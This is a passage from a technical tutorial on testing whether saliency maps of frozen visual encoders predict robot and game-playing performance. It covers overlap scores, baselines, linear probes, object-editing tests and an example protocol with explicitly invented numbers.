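This defence is strongest for encoders with the same architecture, compared at the same layer, on the same images, and with the same centring and sign rule. Differences in grid size or normalisation then can't explain differences between the maps. Kim and colleagues' main encoders share an architecture, so their comparison is a good candidate. It would still need more screens, a map from the untrained encoder, and more than one training run per objective. Kornblith and colleagues' result suggests that runs with different random starts should have similar large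 components. If two runs with the same objective give clearly different maps, a similar difference between objectives is weak evidence that the objective caused it.

The objects must also be large enough for the grid to resolve, and the hypothesis should concern something that could plausibly dominate the features. Eigen-CAM is reasonable for testing whether an encoder separates a large robot arm from a plain table, but poor for testing whether the features encode the speed of a two-pixel ball.

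Even under these conditions, a map is better for choosing which encoders to test first than for ruling any out. Someone checking the map for enemies would reject the encoder in the player–enemy example, even though it records their positions perfectly. CURL's good scores in Boxing suggest that a map can also lead people to underrate a real encoder.

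## Measurements that can confirm or refute a map

Concluding that an encoder is useful because an object is bright in its heatmap takes three steps, and each needs its own measurement. Measuring the map's overlap with the object's outline tests whether the map falls on the object. A linear probe tests whether the encoder represents the object, and changing the object tests whether a policy uses it.

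### Scoring a map against a mask

A mask is a grid with a 1 at every pixel that belongs to the object and a 0 everywhere else. Simulators can produce masks automatically. In *Robots Pre-train Robots*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) marked a few points by hand on the robot's gripper and the relevant objects, and the segmentation model SAM 2 then outlined the gripper and objects throughout each video. Such masks make it practical to score maps on hundreds of frames, instead of judging one screen per game by eye as in the Atari study.

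Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, compare a map $H$ with a mask $M$ by its average brightness inside and outside the object:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{ij} H_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} M_{ij}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\sum_{ij} H_{ij}(1-M_{ij})}{\sum_{ij}(1-M_{ij})}.$$

Dividing $\alpha$ by the average brightness of the whole map gives lift, the measure used earlier for brain scans and photographs.

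Suppose an object fills two cells of a 6×6 map, with brightness 1.0 and 0.6, and the other 34 cells have brightness 0.1. Then $\alpha$ is 0.8, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the lift is 5.8. If the other cells have brightness 0.5 instead, $\alpha$ stays at 0.8, but $\beta$ rises to 0.5 and the lift falls to 1.5. The pointing game counts both maps as equally correct because the brightest cell is on the object in both. Hundal and colleagues criticise the pointing game for this reason and report intersection over union (IoU) instead.

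IoU requires a brightness threshold, and the choice of threshold can determine the result. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* avoids this choice by using pixel average precision. At each possible threshold, precision is the share of pixels above the threshold that belong to the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that are above the threshold. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. A map unrelated to the object gets a score about equal to the fraction of the image that the object covers.

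### Baselines and settings

Photographers tend to put objects in the middle, so a blurred spot at the centre of every image already scores well. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) gives a simple formula for a 224×224 image:

$$C_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{(i-111.5)^2+(j-111.5)^2}{2\cdot 56^2}\right).$$

*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* compared such a spot with the original class activation map (CAM), averaging the scores over three networks. The ImageNet scores are based on bounding boxes and the others on masks.

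| Images | CAM | Centre spot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.4 | 48.9 |
| Birds (CUB) | 70.8 | 55.9 |
| OpenImages | 60.5 | 46.7 |

The spot gets 77–79% of CAM's score without looking at the image.

In a game, the centre of the screen may be an easy baseline to beat. If the player stays in one part of the screen, as in Space Invaders, the player's average mask over other episodes is a better baseline.

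The other necessary baseline is an untrained encoder, whose results depend on how its weights are initialised. When Cao and Wu switched their untrained ResNet-50 from its usual random initialisation to Xavier initialisation, another common scheme, its success rate on ImageNet fell from 48.2% to 42.2%. Across three sets of weights drawn with the usual scheme, the rate varied by only 0.6 points. The baseline should therefore use the same initialisation scheme as the trained encoder, with several random seeds.

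The layer, centring and sign rule need to be fixed before anyone sees the scores. Choosing the sign in each frame by which version fits the mask better would use the mask to improve the map it is supposed to test. Even a map that made a random half of the pixels bright would then cover at least half the object in every frame. The share of variance $\eta_1$ should be reported with the overlap score.

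### Does overlap predict performance?

In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) trained robot policies on 15 frozen encoders and ran 9,000 simulated evaluations over ten tasks, with changed lighting, changed textures or distracting objects. For the ten vision transformers, they also measured how well the class token's attention in the last block matched object outlines in PASCAL VOC photographs.

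This overlap strongly predicted which transformers would perform well after the visual changes, while ImageNet accuracy and a preference for shape over texture did not. Success in the original scenes was also an unreliable predictor, since one transformer's success rate fell from 39.86% to 6.63% when the scenes changed.

Burns and colleagues then compared two encoders on a real robot that had to pick up a screwdriver. MoCo-v3, which had the higher overlap, succeeded in four of ten trials, and MVP, an encoder designed for control, succeeded in none. The difference is suggestive, but one at least this large in either direction would occur about 9% of the time if the encoders were equally good.

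Their overlap score measured attention on ordinary photographs, so it can't confirm a particular Eigen-CAM map. Jiang and colleagues came closer by scoring maps of the robot scenes. They computed Grad-CAM maps for demonstrations of 20 simulated tasks, turned them into black-and-white masks, and measured their IoU with the gripper and relevant objects. Average IoU had a correlation of 0.93 with the success of policies trained on the frozen encoders.

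This is the best evidence here that overlap can be useful for choosing encoders. But the study covers only six pretrained encoders, so a correlation of 0.93 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.99. The maps also came from Grad-CAM, so the result may not apply to Eigen-CAM.

Their real-robot example is less convincing. In a task of moving a pot to a stove, they say the R3M encoder's map missed the important regions, while MVP's captured the arm and relevant objects. Yet R3M succeeded in four of ten trials and MVP in three. This difference is too small to show that R3M is better, but the result doesn't support judging the encoders by their maps either.

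Hundal and colleagues test more directly whether improving overlap improves performance. Their method, CAMAL, adds a penalty of $\beta-\alpha$ during training to push a network's Grad-CAM map onto the object. They compared it with similar training that used rough object regions from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Four of their 18 comparisons appear below, in percent.

| Network and images | IoU, CAMAL | IoU, CLIP regions | Accuracy, CAMAL | Accuracy, CLIP regions |
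|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pets | 67.1 | 2.5 | 77.8 | 73.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0, pets | 71.3 | 4.4 | 85.4 | 85.7 |
| ViT-B/16, breast ultrasound | 42.8 | 1.8 | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| SwinV2-T, flowers | 72.3 | 12.5 | 97.3 | 98.1 |

CAMAL had far higher IoU in all 18 comparisons but higher accuracy in only half of them. The researchers also trained game-playing agents in four environments based on the shooter Doom, with five runs per environment and method. Compared with ordinary training, overlap rose significantly, but the gain in average return was not statistically significant.

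CAMAL trains the map directly, so its overlap scores may be less informative than those of an encoder not trained to produce a good map. Still, the experiment shows that high overlap doesn't guarantee better performance. In Jiang and colleagues' study, training on robot data may have improved the maps and the policies separately.

### Linear probes in practice

To probe a frozen encoder, record frames from a simulator along with the true state of each scene. Then find weights $W$ and an offset $b$ that predict the state $y$ from the encoder's features $z$:

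$$\min_{W,b}\sum_n \|y_n-Wz_n-b\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2.$$

The second term keeps the weights small, which helps when the features outnumber the frames. The probe's accuracy on new episodes is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_n (y_n-\hat y_n)^2}{\sum_n (y_n-\bar y)^2},$$

where $\hat y_n$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ is the average. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The test must use separate episodes because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random split would reward memorisation.

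Position is the easiest property to probe. Probing speed requires either an encoder that receives several frames or a probe that receives features from more than one moment. For identity, the probe can take the features at an object's location and predict whether the object is the player, an enemy or a shot. The different kinds of object should appear in the same places, because if the player is always at the bottom and enemies are always above, the probe can tell them apart by location alone.

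The probe should also receive the same features as the policy's head. In the earlier 3×3 example, the player's channel was 2 in one cell and 0 elsewhere. A probe that receives the whole grid can find the player, but the channel's average is 2/9 wherever the player is. The probe's success would therefore be little evidence that a head that receives only averages can find the player.

### Decoding the environment's state

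In *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026), Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues examined whether such probes predict success. They tested nine pretrained encoders in three simulators, one of which had two kinds of robot. Linear layers predicted each object's position, orientation, shape and material, as well as the lighting and the robot's joint angles and gripper pose.

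For each property, they rescaled the results so that the best encoder got 1 and the worst got 0, then averaged each encoder's scores across the properties. They compared this average with the success of policies trained on 50 demonstrations per task. The table shows the correlations and those for a segmentation test.

| Environment | State probe | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld | 0.691 | −0.268 |
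| RoboCasa | 0.760 | 0.527 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | 0.871 | −0.475 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX robot | 0.688 | 0.048 |
| Average | 0.753 | −0.042 |

The segmentation results weaken the case for using segmentation as a general guide, but they don't directly refute Burns and colleagues. Dong and colleagues trained a small segmentation head on simulator images, whereas Burns and colleagues measured existing attention on photographs. Dong and colleagues also included convolutional networks and an image generator, which the earlier result did not cover. Segmentation worked best as a guide in RoboCasa, where test scenes differ considerably from training scenes, much as they did in the earlier study.

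The state probe is the better predictor in all four rows, but with only nine encoders, a correlation of 0.691 is compatible with a true value from about 0.05 to 0.93. Dong and colleagues compared five encoders on a real robot over two tasks, with 100 trials per task. Probe scores from the simulator correlated with real success at 0.711, which is encouraging but even more uncertain with only five encoders.

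Dong and colleagues also supplied each object's box and averaged the features inside it, so a high score doesn't show that the encoder can pick out the object by itself. In a transformer, position codes might reveal where the box is even if the features contain little about the object. Probing an untrained encoder would help measure this effect. None of the probes tested for speed, which matters in games such as Pong.

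An encoder can predict some object properties well and still produce policies that usually fail. With the WidowX robot, an encoder trained to fill in hidden image patches (MAE) predicted object position and shape better than the other eight encoders. Yet its policies succeeded in only 3.5% of trials on average, the lowest rate of the nine. R3M had the highest rate, 23%. Dong and colleagues explain that position and shape were poor predictors of success in this environment, and that MAE did badly on properties that predicted success better.

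### Probing for actions and comparing simulation with reality

In *Bridging the Sim2Real Gap*, Yardi, Biruduganti and Ankile (2025) tested 23 encoders on more than 50,000 simulated and real frames of a robot arm building a small table. They used a linear probe to predict the robot's actions instead of the scene's state, and defined the action score as 1 minus the probe's mean squared error. They also compared each encoder's average features for simulated and real images to measure domain invariance, which is how similar the features are across the two sets.

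They compared Grad-CAM maps with these scores for the encoders they ranked best and worst. MCR, which Jiang and colleagues developed, had a high action score, and its maps concentrated on the gripper and objects in both simulated and real images. DinoV2-B had a low action score, and its maps had no clear focus. The maps therefore agreed with the scores for these two encoders, but two extreme cases can't show whether maps would correctly rank the other 21.

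Agreement with domain invariance is harder to judge because the paper is inconsistent about how to read the score. Its formula gives a score of 1 when the simulated and real averages coincide, but the paper also says that a smaller score means better alignment. It describes MCR as having high invariance, yet puts it on the left of a plot where invariance increases to the right. Another weakness of the measure is that an encoder that gave every image identical features would be perfectly invariant but useless.

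Yardi and colleagues ran no robot trials, so whether their scores predict success is untested. In the study by Burns and colleagues, the best encoder designed for manipulation ranked seventh of 15, but Yardi and colleagues write that the study found better generalisation from encoders trained on manipulation data.

Dong and colleagues tested a related measure, the action error of policies trained on five demonstrations per task. They compared each encoder with the others that the measure had ranked in the wrong order relative to it, and recorded the largest gap in success rate. Averaged over encoders and environments, this gap was 8.9 percentage points for action error and 3.5 for the state probe. Predicting a demonstrator's actions is therefore not necessarily a better test than decoding the scene, even though it seems closer to the task.

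### Changing the object

A probe can't show whether a policy uses the information that the probe detects. To test this, we can remove, move or recolour an object and see how the policy's actions change. Removing the object tests whether its presence matters, moving it tests whether its position matters, and recolouring it tests whether its colour matters or, if colour distinguishes the objects, whether its identity does.

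If a policy gives each action $a$ a probability $\pi(a\mid x)$ for image $x$, the change for an edited image $x'$ is

$$\Delta = \frac12\sum_a |\pi(a\mid x')-\pi(a\mid x)|.$$

Suppose a policy gives left, stay and right the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. After an enemy moves, the probabilities become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so $\Delta$ is 0.5. Moving an irrelevant decoration of the same size by the same distance changes them to 0.65, 0.2 and 0.15, so $\Delta$ is 0.05. The comparison shows that the policy responds specifically to the enemy, not to just any edit.

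Painting over an object may leave a hole unlike anything in the training images, which is also a problem for deletion tests. Atrey and colleagues avoided this with Toybox, a version of Atari games whose internal state researchers can edit. After an edit, the game draws the new frame by its normal rules, though the frame may still show a situation that never occurs in ordinary play.

Even a well-drawn edit can change several things at once. Moving the player also changes its distance to every enemy, so a new action doesn't show whether the policy responded to the player's position or to one of those distances. If the encoder receives several frames, moving an object in only the latest one makes the object appear to jump. Agents with memory may also respond to the contrast between the edited scene and earlier observations.

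We should measure an edit's effect on the model's behaviour as well as on the map's brightness. In the Amidar test described earlier, Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed, or counted it down from 3,000. The resulting changes in the agent's reward correlated only weakly with changes in the score's brightness on the map (0.04 to 0.27), and only one of the correlations was statistically significant.

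Since that 2019 study, Hung and colleagues have applied a similar idea to whole inputs to test robot critics. Both approaches measure what a network responds to without assuming that a bright region is important.

A policy may detect an object and still act the same when the object is edited out. If an enemy is far away, the best action may be the same with or without it, so the edit should be made in situations where it changes the best action. The policy may also get the same information from another source, such as a second camera. A positive result applies to the encoder and head together, because another head trained on the same encoder might ignore the object.

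Editing the features can test more directly whether the policy uses what a probe reads. If a probe reads the object's position along a unit direction $w$, replacing the features $z$ with $z-(z\cdot w)w$ removes that signal before they reach the head. A change in action shows that the head responds to this direction. But the edited features may be unlike any in training, and the same information may remain in other directions.

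### A protocol for two frozen encoders

Suppose a robot has to pick a red block from a moving conveyor belt and leave a blue one. Two frozen transformers, A and B, have the same architecture, and each receives two consecutive frames, taken 0.1 seconds apart, as a single input. The red block covers 40×40 pixels of a 224×224 image, or about six cells of the 14×14 map, so the grid is fine enough to resolve it.

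1. **Fix the settings.** Use the same layer for both encoders, remove the class token, centre the features and make the larger extreme positive. The block is small, so this sign rule is reasonable. Choose pixel average precision as the overlap score and report $\eta_1$.
2. **Form a hypothesis.** Look at 20 frames, then set them aside. Suppose A's maps are bright on the red block and B's are bright along the edge of the belt. The hypothesis is that A represents the block's position, speed and colour better than B, and that policies using A will therefore pick it up more often.
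3. **Test the map.** Score 1,000 frames from 100 new episodes. Compare both encoders with three untrained ones, a centre spot and the block's average mask. Estimate uncertainty by resampling whole episodes.
4. **Test the encoders.** Train probes for position, speed and colour on separate episodes, and repeat this with the untrained encoders. Make sure that red and blue blocks appear in the same places and at the same speeds.
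5. **Test the policies.** Train five heads per encoder on the same demonstrations, with different random seeds, and run 100 trials with each. If another way of training the head is a realistic option, repeat the comparison with it.
6. **Change the block.** Have the simulator move it in both frames, remove it or swap its colour, and apply equal changes to an irrelevant object. Then move the block in only the earlier frame, which changes its apparent speed but not its current position.

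The last edit allows a precise prediction. If the block appears 0.5 cm further back in the earlier frame, its apparent speed rises by 5 cm per second, so a robot that needs one second to reach the belt should aim 5 cm further ahead.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Measurement | A | B | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the red block | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
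| Position probe, $R^2$ | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Speed probe, $R^2$ | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Colour probe, accuracy | 97% | 98% | 90% |
| Shift in aim after moving the block 5 cm | 4.6 cm | 4.7 cm | – |
| Shift in aim after raising its speed by 5 cm/s | 0.8 cm | 4.2 cm | – |
| Successful picks | 41% | 68% | – |

If the centre spot and average mask score below 0.2, the overlap test confirms that A's map falls on the block and that training contributed to this. The probe results contradict the rest of the hypothesis, because both encoders represent position and colour about equally well and B represents speed much better than A does. The edits show that B's policies also use the speed, while A's policies tend to reach for where the block was.

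If A had done better on every probe but its policies had succeeded no more often, the edits could have shown whether its heads were ignoring the extra information. If A's overlap had been no higher than that of the untrained encoders, there would have been no reason to credit its bright map to training, though A could still have been the better encoder.

The probes are fast enough to run on every candidate encoder, including those with unpromising maps. For a ResNet in MetaWorld, Dong and colleagues' state probe took about four minutes on one graphics card, while training and evaluating a full policy took about 30 hours.
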